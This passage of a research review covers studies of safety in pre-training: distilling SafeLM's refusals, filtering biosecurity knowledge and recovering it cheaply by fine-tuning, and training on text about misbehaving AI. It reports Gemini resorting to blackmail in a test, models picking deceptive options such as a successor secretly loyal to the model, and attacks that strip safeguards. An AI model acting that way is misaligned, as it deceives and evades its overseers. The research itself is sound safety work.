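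SafeLM did much better in a second study. In *Can Native Safety Travel?*, Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeated the GSM8K test with the released version of SafeLM. Its average attack success rate on the same four sets of requests rose only from 0.16% to 0.80%. The rate for the standard SmolLM2 model of the same size, given the same kind of safety training, rose from 2.58% to 14.16%. Both final rates are far below those of Maini and colleagues, perhaps because the decoding and fine-tuning settings differed, but SafeLM had the lower final rate in both studies.

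SafeLM was also much less capable than the safety-trained SmolLM2, averaging 27.4% on four tests of general ability, compared with 48.0%. The model that Maini and colleagues trained on unchanged pages averages 27.7% on the same tests, so SmolLM2 seems to be a stronger model for reasons unrelated to the safety data. Shang and colleagues, however, treat the gap as a possible side effect of safety pre-training.

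That also makes it a poor control for the safety comparison. The judge in these tests counts a reply as harmful only if it is clear and substantial, so a weak model may score as safe partly because it answers badly. The comparison within Maini and colleagues' experiment is fairer because their models all had about the same general ability.

### When to start

Maini and colleagues applied their measures from the first token of pre-training. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), several of whom had worked on SafeLM, tested later starts. They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens each, one series with the warning tag and another without it. The models switched from only the safest data to the mixture with rewritten pages and refusals after 0%, 20% or 60% of the tokens, or never, which the paper lists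 as a start at 100%.

They tested the models at several stages, with ordinary decoding and with SafeBeam. The table shows which start gave the lowest attack success rate.

| Test | Ordinary decoding | SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After post-training | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After benign fine-tuning on GSM8K | About 20% | 0% |
| Under attack with GCG | No clear difference | 20% or 60% |

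SafeBeam depends on predicting the warning tag accurately, which would explain why more training with the tag helps. For ordinary decoding, Sam and colleagues suggest that a model may first need a good understanding of language and the world, and that safety training too early might teach it shallow rules of thumb. They did not test this hypothesis.

With SafeBeam, an early start gave the best protection against plain harmful requests, but a later start protected better against GCG attacks, which optimise the wording of the request. A developer using SafeBeam would have to decide which protection matters more.

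Under ordinary decoding, the base model trained only on safe data was the least safe of the four. Sam and colleagues take this as support for the earlier safe-only result. However, their experiment shows only that rewritten pages and refusals are better than safe pages alone. It does not show that safe pages alone are worse than the ordinary web, because none of their models trained on unchanged pages.

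Leaving out these lessons did not improve the safe-only model's general ability. It averaged 36.1% on seven tests, against 37.2% for the model that had them from the start. On TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, it answered 6.0% correctly, against 12.7% for the other model. Starting the lessons early made models slightly more willing to answer harmless requests under ordinary decoding, but slightly more likely to refuse them with SafeBeam.

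Sam and colleagues also trained probes to distinguish safe from harmful web pages using a model's activations. The probes did best on models trained with the tag from the start. Without the tag, starting earlier helped only a little. The tagged models' good separation is to be expected, because they learned throughout pre-training to predict a token that appears only in pages with a high harm score, and the probes sorted pages by the same kind of score. This separation may explain why SafeBeam works well in these models, but it isn't independent evidence that they understand harm more deeply.

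The main weakness of the study is that a later start also means a smaller dose of safety data. The 0% model trained on the safety mixture for all 600 billion tokens, the 20% model for 480 billion and the 60% model for 240 billion. Sam and colleagues acknowledge this and reply that more safety data did not consistently produce a safer model, so timing must matter too. But an intermediate dose could be best, which would produce the same pattern even if timing had no effect. Li and colleagues found that an intermediate dose worked best with 4chan text. To separate the effects of timing and dose, a researcher could give several models the same amount of safety data at different points in training.

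The small differences between starts may also be partly due to chance. The error bands on the attack success rates come from sampling replies five times from the same models, so they do not measure how much the results would vary if the researchers repeated pre-training.

### Passing SafeLM's safety on to other models

Few developers will pre-train a model from scratch just to make its refusals more durable. Shang and colleagues asked whether an existing model could acquire this durability from SafeLM through distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher model's predictions.

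In the version that worked best, the student writes the text. It gets a prompt from SafeLM's rewritten pages, refusal dialogues or moral lessons and generates a continuation. At each token, the training program compares the student's probabilities for the next token with those of SafeLM and adjusts the student's weights to bring them closer. This is called on-policy distillation. The difference between the two sets of probabilities at one position is

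D = Σ p(v) × log(p(v) / q(v)),

where p(v) is the student's probability for token v, q(v) is the teacher's, and the sum runs over the tokens under comparison. Suppose the student has begun to explain how to make a weapon. It gives 80% to a token that continues the instructions and 20% to one that breaks them off, while SafeLM gives 10% and 90%. Then D is about 1.36 (with natural logarithms). It falls to zero when the student's probabilities match SafeLM's.

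A student trained only by distillation would also pick up SafeLM's weaknesses. Shang and colleagues therefore combined distillation with ordinary training on sample conversations, weighting distillation at 70% and the conversations at 30%. For comparison, they also used an off-policy version, in which SafeLM writes the text and the student learns to predict it.

The table gives average attack success rates on the four sets of harmful requests before and after fine-tuning on GSM8K, with average accuracy on four general tests.

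| Model and method | Before | After | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeLM (1.7 billion parameters) | 0.16% | 0.80% | 27.4% |
| SmolLM2 (1.7 billion), safety training only | 2.58% | 14.16% | 48.0% |
| SmolLM2, off-policy distillation | 0.31% | 15.47% | 46.5% |
| SmolLM2, on-policy distillation | 0.16% | 5.16% | 48.2% |
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion), safety training only | 0.55% | 18.74% | 51.3% |
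| Llama 3.2, on-policy distillation | 1.70% | 11.57% | 51.1% |
| Llama 3 (8 billion), safety training only | 0.47% | 16.66% | 52.1% |
| Llama 3, on-policy distillation | 0.44% | 11.86% | 54.5% |

For SmolLM2, on-policy distillation preserved most of the safety without reducing general ability. Off-policy distillation made the model look just as safe at first, but the benefit disappeared after fine-tuning. Shang and colleagues explain that SafeLM rarely starts a harmful answer, so a student that sees only SafeLM's texts gets little practice in stopping one partway through. The choice of teacher also mattered. On-policy distillation from a teacher with only ordinary safety training led to a rate of 15.82% after fine-tuning.

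The Llama models split text into tokens differently from SafeLM, which makes the probabilities harder to compare. "Ammonium", for example, is one token for SafeLM and two for Llama. The researchers had to group tokens that cover the same stretch of text before comparing them. When they instead paired tokens by position, the 3-billion-parameter student ended up at 23.58%, worse than with safety training alone.

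The evidence for the largest student is weak. After fine-tuning, its average compliance rate was 4.8 points lower than the safety-trained model's, but 4.5 of those points come from TDC, where the student complied with 10% of requests and the safety-trained model with 28%. TDC seems to contain only 50 requests, since every rate on it is a multiple of 2%. On JailbreakBench, the student did slightly worse, complying with 18% of requests compared with 15% for the safety-trained model. The result for SmolLM2 is more convincing because the rate fell on all four sets.

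Shang and colleagues also tried the method on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a model that processes images as well as text. After benign fine-tuning on science questions, the version with ordinary safety training complied with 33.26% of harmful requests and the distilled version with 8.82%. SafeLM has never processed an image, so the distilled version must have extended what it learned from text to requests with images.

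All these students had gone through standard pre-training, without SafeLM's rewritten pages and refusals. A model that has learned from ordinary web text can evidently still acquire more durable refusals later. But the students were less robust than SafeLM. When Shang and colleagues replaced 10% of the mathematics problems with harmful questions and answers, the distilled SmolLM2 complied with 51.0% of harmful requests from another test set, and the safety-trained one with 57.4%. With 20% harmful data, the two were about equally unsafe, while SafeLM complied with 23.2%.

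## Filtering out dangerous technical knowledge

Safety training can make a model refuse to explain how to make a weapon, but the model may still contain that knowledge. Further training can undo much of the safety training, as it did in SafeLM and its students. Open-weight models are especially vulnerable because anyone can download their weights and train them further. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), the biosecurity researcher Steph Guerra says that she and her colleagues tested several of these models and found that removing the safeguards was "pretty trivial and low-cost".

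An attacker gains much less by removing a model's refusals if the model never learned the dangerous facts. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested filtering such facts out of the training data. They expect filtering to work better on precise technical knowledge, which appears in few documents, than on general tendencies such as rudeness. They also attacked several of Maini and colleagues' models and found that the filtered ones did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than those trained on unfiltered pages.

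### How the filter works

O'Brien and colleagues wanted to remove knowledge relevant to biological weapons. They used a fairly harmless stand-in: 24,453 scientific papers on related subjects and WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions that experts had written about such material. The filter has two stages:

1. A program searches each document for 6,178 technical terms, which a language model had extracted from the papers. Documents with fewer than two of these terms stay in the corpus. About 92% of the pre-training documents pass at this stage.
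2. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, reads the rest and removes those that score above a threshold.

In a test that included ordinary web pages, the term search caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. Its list includes terms as ordinary as "bioinformatics" and "inactivated vaccine".

The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on a final 50 billion tokens with more scientific text. Their strong filter used only the term search and removed 8.42% of documents from the first phase and 9.36% from the final one. The weak filter was the same in the first phase but added the classifier in the final phase, where it removed 4.96% of documents. The researchers repeated a little text for the filtered models so that all models trained on the same number of tokens.

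Most of the removed documents were probably harmless. Another version removed only documents that the classifier rated as more likely hazardous than not, which made up just 0.94% of the first phase's data. The filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

### What the filtered models still knew

Multiple-choice tests can overstate a model's knowledge. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP-Bio, while random guessing scores 25%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped 405 questions that three other models had answered correctly from the answer options alone. In a second version of the test, the model isn't shown the options together. Instead, the researchers compute the probability the model assigns to each answer and count the most probable one as its choice.

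| Filter | Hazardous biology, multiple choice | Hazardous biology, options hidden | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Weak | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Strong | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |

When the answer options are hidden, the filtered models do about as well as random guessing. On the multiple-choice version, they score about half as far above chance as the unfiltered model does. They may be ruling out implausible answers or inferring some answers from general biology, much as the models in Li, Tang and colleagues' invented medical world inferred which drugs were dangerous.

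Filtering hardly reduced general ability. The weak filter even seems to have improved it, but nearly all of that gain came from one test, in which the model guesses the last word of a passage. The strong filter lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 points.

### Further training and open-book questions

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material by fine-tuning them on the hazardous papers for up to 10,000 steps (adjustments of the weights), or about 305 million tokens. Safeguards added in post-training usually fail within a few hundred steps, but the filtered models' hazardous knowledge stayed well below the unfiltered model's for much longer. Fine-tuning on 80,000 of the documents that the filter had removed taught the models less than fine-tuning on the papers did.

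Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text did not raise the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology. In earlier experiments, benign fine-tuning made models much more willing to comply with harmful requests. The difference makes sense because harmless text can weaken a model's refusals but does not contain the facts that filtering removed. Fine-tuning on the same Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's activations on dangerous topics.

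Filtering offers little protection when someone supplies the facts in a prompt. The researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions that are hard for non-experts but easy for anyone with the abstract of the relevant paper. The models trained on filtered data did well when they had the abstract. A model with a search tool could therefore find much of the removed material if it is online.

Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it much worse at using the abstracts. But none of the defences worked when the researchers first fine-tuned the model on the papers and then gave it the abstract.

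All of these results come from base models of one size answering multiple-choice questions about one subject. An attacker would also need much more than correct answers to make a weapon. Guerra points out in the RAND interview that they would still have to obtain materials, then build, test and release the agent.

### Anthropic's experiment

Anthropic ran a similar experiment covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) compared six classifiers for finding hazardous documents. They had no labelled documents, so they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write texts to test the classifiers on. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, instructed to flag hazardous content, was the best classifier, with an F1 score of 0.96. A much smaller model, fine-tuned for the task, scored 0.94 and needed little enough computation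 to run on the whole corpus.

The researchers pre-trained pairs of models from scratch, one on unfiltered data and one on filtered data with the same number of documents. At their chosen threshold, filtering lowered accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8% (each ±0.4 points). Random guessing gives 25%, so the margin over guessing fell by a third, from 8.7 to 5.8 points. Scores on tests of general knowledge, science, code and prose did not drop significantly. Results for mathematics varied with the threshold.

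The effect is smaller than in *Deep Ignorance*, but the unfiltered model also had less knowledge to begin with. Chen and colleagues describe it only as medium-sized. They also seem to have chosen the threshold using results from the same tests, which could make the trade-off look slightly better than it is.

Chen and colleagues also had Claude 3.5 Sonnet double-check the documents that the small classifier had flagged. The model trained on the resulting data did slightly better on the weapons questions than the model trained on unfiltered data, even though Claude had scored highest in the classifier test. They suspect that the artificial test documents differed too much from real web pages. A high F1 score therefore doesn't guarantee that a filter will remove the right knowledge.

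Chen and colleagues did not test whether fine-tuning could restore what the filter had removed.

### Protein models

A protein is a chain of amino acids that biologists can write as a string of letters. A protein language model learns from millions of these strings by predicting hidden letters. Biologists use these models to predict, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein. Since the same ability could help someone design a more dangerous virus, some developers remove viral proteins from the training data.

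In October 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, published *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026). The study compared four filters by training models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, using the design of ESM-2, a popular protein model. The broadest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, or 4.8% of the entries in the training data. The narrowest removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans, or 0.11%.

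Filtering had a greater effect on larger models. One test measured the correlation between the models' rankings of mutations by effect and laboratory measurements, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. Filtering out all viral proteins lowered the correlation for viral mutations by 0.068 in the 650-million-parameter model and by 0.124 in the 3-billion-parameter model. It caused no significant drop in smaller models.

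The gap grows because larger models benefit more from viral data. The correlation for viral mutations rose by 0.196 between the smallest and largest models without the filter, but by only 0.071 with it. For other proteins, it rose by about 0.23 with or without the filter. Maiwald and colleagues cite two studies that found the same trend in ordinary language models, with up to 1.8 and 5 billion parameters.

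The average combines very different results for different viruses. One family accounts for about three-quarters of the loss in predicting hidden letters and is the only one with a statistically clear drop in the mutation test. Two others showed almost no drop. Maiwald and colleagues also trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, so some differences between sizes may be due to chance.

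The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on the viral proteins they had left out, which restored the lost performance at every size. Computing cost around $1 for the 150-million-parameter model, $14 for the 650-million-parameter model, and between $47 and $79 for the largest. If the cost kept growing in proportion to size, restoring a model 100 times larger than that would cost roughly $5,000 to $8,000, which many organisations could afford.

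*The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Siegel and Henderson, 2025) describes an even faster recovery in Evo 2, a model trained on DNA. Its developers had left viruses that infect humans out of its training data. Fine-tuning on related viruses restored its ability to model the missing ones in 50 steps, which took less than an hour on a single H100, a common AI chip.

### Why the results on durability differ

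O'Brien and colleagues report that filtering withstands a great deal of further training, while Maiwald and colleagues conclude that it is not durable. Much of this disagreement comes from the different standards they used. O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with post-training safeguards, which are much easier to remove. Maiwald and colleagues considered how much an attack would cost, and they estimate that one full run of O'Brien and colleagues' attack costs about $50, assuming the attacker already has the data.

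O'Brien and colleagues say that 10,000 steps is not very many, since anyone able to run 100 steps could easily run thousands more. With more training, their models might also have caught up. The attack took about 13 exaFLOPs, or 13 billion billion calculations (using the common estimate of six calculations per parameter per token). The largest protein model needed 14 to 24 exaFLOPs to recover fully. The models are too different to compare exactly, but the attack on the language models was not clearly heavier.

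Access to data may be a more important difference. Maiwald and colleagues could fine-tune their models on the exact proteins they had removed, and most such data is public. An attacker trying to restore a language model's knowledge must find suitable technical texts and may need expertise to recognise them. O'Brien and colleagues note that the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, and think that good data could become the main obstacle. However, part of that money paid for writing test questions, and the papers in their attack came from PubMed, a public database, so collecting the papers alone may cost far less.

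The tests also differ. Maiwald and colleagues measured, among other abilities, how well a protein model predicts viral proteins, and fine-tuning on viral proteins trains that ability directly. A language model has to absorb facts from long papers and apply them to differently worded questions, which probably takes more training.

*Deep Ignorance*'s lead author, O'Brien, has written that filtering alone is not enough to make open-weight models safe, and worries that companies treat it as a robust solution. He expects aggressive filtering to work less well as models become more capable.

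### Filtering behaviours out of post-training data

Filtering training data to remove a behaviour can fail even when developers know which examples display it. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail*, an informal Google DeepMind research update from June 2026, examines this problem in post-training and reports preliminary results. SFT stands for supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on sample replies, often written by another model called the teacher.

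The researchers studied three unwanted behaviours in Gemini 3 Flash. The model sometimes doubted that the year was 2026, sometimes resorted to blackmail in a contrived test scenario, and expressed negative emotion when the researchers repeatedly told it that it was wrong. To trace the source, they fine-tuned the base model on 10,000 prompts from the training data of Olmo 3, an open model, paired with replies from one of two sources. The fine-tuned model still doubted the year and resorted to blackmail when the replies came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, but did neither when they were the ones Olmo 3 had trained on. Negative emotion depended little on which model had written the replies, and the researchers did not pursue it further.

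They then looked for the prompts responsible for the other two behaviours, confusion about the year and blackmail. They found 734 prompts that had led one of the teachers to mention a date. Using Olmo's replies for these prompts and Gemini's for the rest removed the confusion about the year, but leaving the prompts out, as a filter would, had almost no effect. The results were the same for blackmail with the 540 prompts that had led to role-play.

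The researchers suggest that the remaining Gemini replies contain milder forms of the behaviour, or fit a general character from which the model infers the rest of that character's behaviour. In either case, better examples can correct a behaviour when removing bad ones doesn't. This finding resembles Maini and colleagues' result with rewritten pages, although it comes from a different training stage and concerns behaviours that have little to do with harmful text. It also fits O'Brien and colleagues' view that a tendency can come from many parts of the data.

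### What developers filter

*Deep Ignorance* lists documents from 2025 in which Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic say that they filter pre-training data for harmful content. None of these documents explains precisely what the developer removed, how much it removed, what method it used or how well the filtering worked.

OpenAI is more specific about the purpose. In the documentation for its open-weight model of August 2025, it wrote that it had filtered the data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge" (quoted in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons*, 2025). Stella Biderman, who co-wrote *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that AI companies are "incredibly secretive" about pre-training, partly because of competition and copyright.

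Developers of biological models have described their filters more clearly. Maiwald and colleagues cite a 2025 paper on the protein model ESM3-open, whose developers removed a large set of viral proteins from its training data, and a 2026 paper on Evo 2, whose developers removed the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (a group that includes animals, plants and fungi). GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes such filters as a way to slow or deter attackers, since anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model on public data.

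## Pre-training on text about misbehaving AI

Web corpora contain a lot of text about AI, much of it about AI going wrong. Plot summaries of *2001: A Space Odyssey* describe HAL 9000, a computer that kills astronauts who plan to switch it off, and safety researchers publish essays on how future systems might deceive their developers. Such text is usually not hateful and doesn't explain how to make weapons, so filters for toxicity or dangerous knowledge would leave most of it in the corpus. It may still affect how a model behaves as a chat assistant, because the assistant is also supposed to be an AI.

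In a 2025 essay, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner used the term self-fulfilling misalignment for the possibility that training a model on text about misbehaving AI makes it misbehave. An AI is misaligned if it pursues goals its developers did not intend, for example by lying to them or resisting a shutdown. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this possibility by varying the amount of text about badly or well-behaved AI in the models' training data. Adding examples of well-behaved AI changed the models' answers far more than removing text about AI did. However, the paper measured this with multiple-choice questions, and OpenAI found no consistent effect in more realistic tests.

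### How a description could become behaviour

If a text starts with "You are an AI" and describes a situation, a base model predicts what an AI would do next from how its training documents describe AIs. If the AIs in those documents usually lie to protect themselves, a lie becomes a likely continuation. During post-training, developers often tell the model that it is an AI.

Tice and colleagues use the term "alignment prior" for the range of good and bad behaviour that a base model produces when it plays a particular character. The hypothesis is that text about AI shapes this prior for the character "AI assistant", and that some of the effect remains after post-training.

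### Four versions of the training data

The models were the same size as those in *Deep Ignorance* and had about as much training data, with a final 50 billion tokens of higher-quality material in a stage called midtraining. The ordinary model was based on the unfiltered one from that study, and O'Brien worked on both studies.

The second model trained on data without most of the text about AI. A filter removed documents that contained terms such as "OpenAI", "Skynet" or "large language models". It also removed documents that mentioned an AI, a robot or a similar being together with a word such as "kills" or "dangerous". The filter flagged 9.3% of the web text and 7.9% of the midtraining data, and the researchers repeated other documents to replace what it removed.

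The other two models were trained on the ordinary data plus 5.5 billion tokens of artificial documents, about 1% of the total. One model's documents showed AIs behaving badly, and the other's showed them behaving well.

Language models wrote all of these documents. Claude Opus 4.5 first wrote 2,671 test questions based on blog posts, essays and podcasts about AI risk. Each question describes a situation and gives an AI two options, one aligned and one misaligned. For each question, other models, including GPT-5 Mini, then wrote about 2,800 documents in which an AI takes the aligned action and about as many in which it takes the misaligned one. The documents include invented research papers, news stories, textbook chapters and film summaries. The models' instructions were to explain why the AI chose one option and rejected the other, without repeating the options word for word.

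The two sets of documents cover the same situations in the same formats, so they are good controls for each other. A comparison with the ordinary model is less well controlled because that model saw no artificial documents.

### The misalignment score

One question is based on *AI 2027*, a near-future scenario in which an AI tries to make its successor loyal to itself. The question puts the model in charge of designing its successor. The model can make the successor adopt the developers' goals, or build one that appears to follow those goals but is loyal to the model's own values. The second option counts as misaligned. The artificial documents include two textbook chapters about this situation, one for each choice.

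The misalignment score is the share of questions for which a model picks the misaligned option, so lower is better. Random guessing scores 50%. Tice and colleagues averaged the score over four wordings, with the options in both orders. The test also has 1,503 textbook-based questions, for which the researchers made no artificial documents.

All four models received the same post-training, with 2.15 million sample conversations followed by DPO. The table gives their scores before and after post-training. The base models were tested with prompts that described the model as an AI, and the post-trained models were tested with the instruction "You are an AI assistant".

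| Training data | Article questions, before | Article questions, after | Textbook questions, before | Textbook questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.7% | 41.0% | 39.6% | 38.8% |
| Text about AI removed | 30.9% | 31.4% | 21.7% | 25.7% |
| Bad examples added | 50.8% | 26.8% | 40.1% | 19.1% |
| Good examples added | 9.2% | 12.4% | 5.9% | 9.6% |

Adding good examples lowered the score on the article questions from 45% to 9%. After post-training, the gap between the model trained on these examples and the ordinary one shrank from about 36 points to 29. When the instruction also asked for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the gap was 24 points, with the ordinary model scoring 33.5% and the other 9.3%. Post-training may have changed the scores so little because its safety examples mostly concerned harmful requests and toxicity, while the test covers deception, power-seeking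 and similar risks.

Removing text about AI lowered the score by 14 points, but this doesn't show that negative portrayals caused the difference, because the filter also removed neutral and positive text. The ordinary model also had the strongest tendency to choose an option by its position, which may have raised its score. Each question appears in both orders, so always choosing the first option gives a score of exactly 50%.

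The bad examples seem to have done little harm. They raised the base model's score on the article questions to 51%, which is no worse than guessing, and barely affected its score on the textbook questions. After post-training, this model did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad examples early in training may make the behaviour easier to correct later, as Li and colleagues found with 4chan posts.

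### Adding the examples later

The result for bad examples changed when they came late in training. The researchers trained more models, for which they included the bad examples only in midtraining or only in an extra billion tokens of training afterwards. Each model trained on about 500 million tokens of artificial documents, a tenth or less of the original amount. The table gives scores on the article questions.

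| When the examples appeared | Bad examples, before post-training | Bad examples, after | Good examples, before post-training | Good examples, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throughout | 50.8% | 26.8% | 9.2% | 12.4% |
| Only in midtraining | 67.2% | 46.8% | 6.0% | 20.2% |
| Only after midtraining | 73.5% | 47.5% | 0.9% | 14.4% |

Placing the examples of bad AI late in training raised the base models' misalignment scores well above 50%, which guessing cannot explain. After post-training, these models still scored worse than the ordinary model, at 47% or 48% against 41%. This is the study's best evidence for self-fulfilling misalignment, although in normal pre-training, text about bad AI is spread throughout the data rather than concentrated at the end.

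Tice and colleagues have no clear explanation for why bad examples throughout training had the opposite effect. Part of the pattern may be chance, because they trained one model per condition, at about $35,000 each, and their reported error margins cover only differences in the wording and order of the questions.

Good examples helped at every stage, so a developer could add them to an existing base model. Combining them with the filter made little difference after post-training, when the filtered model trained on good examples throughout scored 10.6%. The drawback was a drop in average accuracy on seven tests of general ability, from 49% to between 45% and 47%.

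### A better character or better answers?

A model could score well because it has learned that AIs behave well, or because it has learned the right answers to this kind of question. Simple memorisation can't explain the result, because the good examples lowered the score on the textbook questions from 40% to 6% without any documents about those situations. But Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both sets of questions, in the same format and on many of the same subjects. The results therefore show that the effect extends to new situations, but not whether it extends to new subjects or new kinds of test.

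Stories about good AIs had much less effect on the score than the targeted documents did. Tice and colleagues added friendly AI characters to out-of-copyright fiction, such as a steadfast AI companion for Huckleberry Finn. They used about 880 million tokens of these stories in midtraining, more than they had used of the targeted documents. The hypothesis doesn't easily explain the weaker effect, because the stories also portray AI as good.

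The team posted a first version of *Alignment Pretraining* (2025) on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research. One reader suspected that the targeted documents worked mainly because they were so similar to the test questions. The team replied that the stories are mostly plot and scenery, with little about how the AI behaves. The final paper treats both explanations as possible. Using targeted documents on subjects that the test does not cover would help to distinguish between them.

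Another reader warned against filtering because a model trained without any text about AI would not know which actions people consider wrong for an AI to take, and might draw the wrong conclusions if later training accidentally rewarded one of them. The team agreed that developers should not filter out this text and recommended adding good examples instead. These examples often describe an AI that considers a bad action and rejects it, much as the moral-education texts in Maini and colleagues' data explain what is wrong with a harmful page.

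The good examples also did not protect the model against later harmful training. Fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad advice can make a model behave badly in general, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned all four models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous suggestions about extreme sports. All of them became broadly misaligned, and none was consistently more resistant than the others. After fine-tuning on the financial advice, the model with good examples recommended "absolute censorship" when asked what it would do as ruler of the world.

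Benign fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions and Python code did not undo the improvement. The first version of the paper reported that such training moved each model back towards its score before post-training. The effect disappeared when the team repeated the experiment with much more data, and they withdrew the claim.

### Do the answers predict conduct?

Choosing an option on a test is different from acting on it. Tice and colleagues give some evidence that their questions measure real misalignment, since models with emergent misalignment scored much worse on them. But their own models were too weak for tests in which an AI works on long tasks with tools.

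OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) describes such tests with a more capable model, similar to the company's o4-mini. The researchers trained one copy on 230,000 of the documents about good AIs and another on 230,000 about bad AIs. Each set contained about 340 million tokens. A third copy was trained on neither set. All three then received reasoning training on mathematics, code and similar tasks, but no safety training.

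On the multiple-choice questions, the copies ranked as expected, with the one trained on good examples first and the one trained on bad examples last, but the differences were smaller than in the original study. In chat tests, both copies trained on the documents did at least as well as the third. Those two usually scored about the same, though the copy trained on good examples did better on a blackmail test and the one trained on bad examples did better on a test of concern for human well-being. In tests where the model acts as an agent, such as impossible coding tasks that might lead it to cheat, all three had similar average scores.

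OpenAI suggests that the documents may make a model pay more attention to alignment whether the AI in them behaves well or badly. That would explain why bad examples sometimes helped, but not why they made the multiple-choice scores worse. The experiment used only one mixture and a fairly small amount of text, added after pre-training, so good examples throughout pre-training could still have a more lasting effect.

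In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested the broader idea with different documents and models of up to 110 billion parameters. They invented a world in which AI dispatchers assign ships' crews to trading runs, either by following fair rules or by choosing the cheapest crew. They trained the largest model on 190 million tokens about rule-following dispatchers, then on 8,192 sample decisions in which the rules and the lowest price led to the same choice. In new cases where the two conflicted, the model followed the rules 90% of the time.

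When the researchers replaced just 164 of the sample decisions with ones that favoured the lowest price over the rules, this fell to 13%. In conversation, the model could still state the rules and endorsed them about as often as before. Its answers about its values clearly did not predict its decisions, although the task was simple and artificial.

In another test, the sample decisions demonstrated only five of the dispatchers' seven rules. Training on the documents raised compliance with the other two from 19% to 53% in the largest model and from 26% to 37% in one with 27 billion parameters. The documents had some effect on behaviour that the later training did not demonstrate, but the effect was not reliable.

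Other results from 2026 are more favourable. Baines and colleagues cite Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, which found that training on documents about the company's principles for its model improved behaviour in agent tests, and that the improvement could survive reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with rewards). They also cite *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), which O'Brien, Tice and other members of the original team wrote with Tomek Korbak, the lead author of OpenAI's test. It found that midtraining can influence which traits a model generalises from later training, but that the effect depends on the training settings and on cues in the prompt.

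## Further training on low-quality social media posts

Developers sometimes update an existing model through continual pre-training, which means training it to predict more text, such as recent web pages or documents from one field. This costs far less than pre-training a model from scratch, so researchers can compare many mixtures of data. If the model is already a finished assistant, the new text can weaken its safety training.

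In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) used this design to test whether trivial posts from Twitter/X damage a model. Few of the posts are hateful or dangerous, so the experiment helps answer whether text has to be harmful to make a model less safe. The models became less safe on average, but the effect varied widely between them. In the model the researchers studied most closely, ordinary web pages caused about half as much damage as the posts.

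### Two kinds of junk

Xing and colleagues started with 1 million public posts from 2021 to 2023 and defined junk in two ways. The first definition is based on a post's length and popularity, regardless of its content. Junk posts have fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, retweets, replies and quotes in total, while control posts have more than 100 tokens and no reactions.

The second definition depends on content. GPT-4o-mini sorted the posts into low-quality ones, such as clickbait, conspiracy theories, spam and boasts about a perfect lifestyle, and high-quality ones, which served as controls. Three researchers also labelled a sample of the posts, and their labels matched GPT-4o-mini's 76% of the time.

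Each training set contained 1.22 million tokens, of which 0%, 20%, 50%, 80% or 100% were junk and the rest came from the matching controls. The researchers trained four assistants on each mixture, with three passes through the text: Llama 3 8B, two sizes of Qwen2.5, and Qwen3 4B.

Continual pre-training makes an assistant worse at following instructions, so Xing and colleagues then fine-tuned every model on 5,000 examples from Alpaca, including the original assistants, to get a fair baseline. But fine-tuning on Alpaca can itself remove many refusals, even though the data is benign, so even the baseline models had probably lost some of their safety.

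### Safety scores

The researchers used AdvBench and messages from the HH-RLHF dataset in which people had tried to make an assistant misbehave. GPT-4o rated the risk of each reply from 1 to 5, and the researchers rescaled the ratings so that 100 is the worst score. A partly harmful reply also raises the score, so it is not an attack success rate. The table gives the AdvBench results.

| Model and kind of junk | Baseline | 0% junk | 20% | 50% | 80% | 100% |
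|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, viral | 61.4 | 68.0 | 68.6 | 89.0 | 90.6 | 88.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, viral | 37.8 | 43.2 | 43.0 | 54.2 | 61.0 | 44.4 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, viral | 67.0 | 71.2 | 80.2 | 77.0 | 77.2 | 88.0 |
| Qwen3 4B, viral | 23.2 | 39.0 | 42.6 | 42.0 | 43.6 | 46.4 |
| Llama 3 8B, low-quality | 61.4 | 83.8 | 85.4 | 89.6 | 89.8 | 84.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, low-quality | 37.8 | 30.8 | 34.8 | 34.6 | 46.2 | 36.4 |
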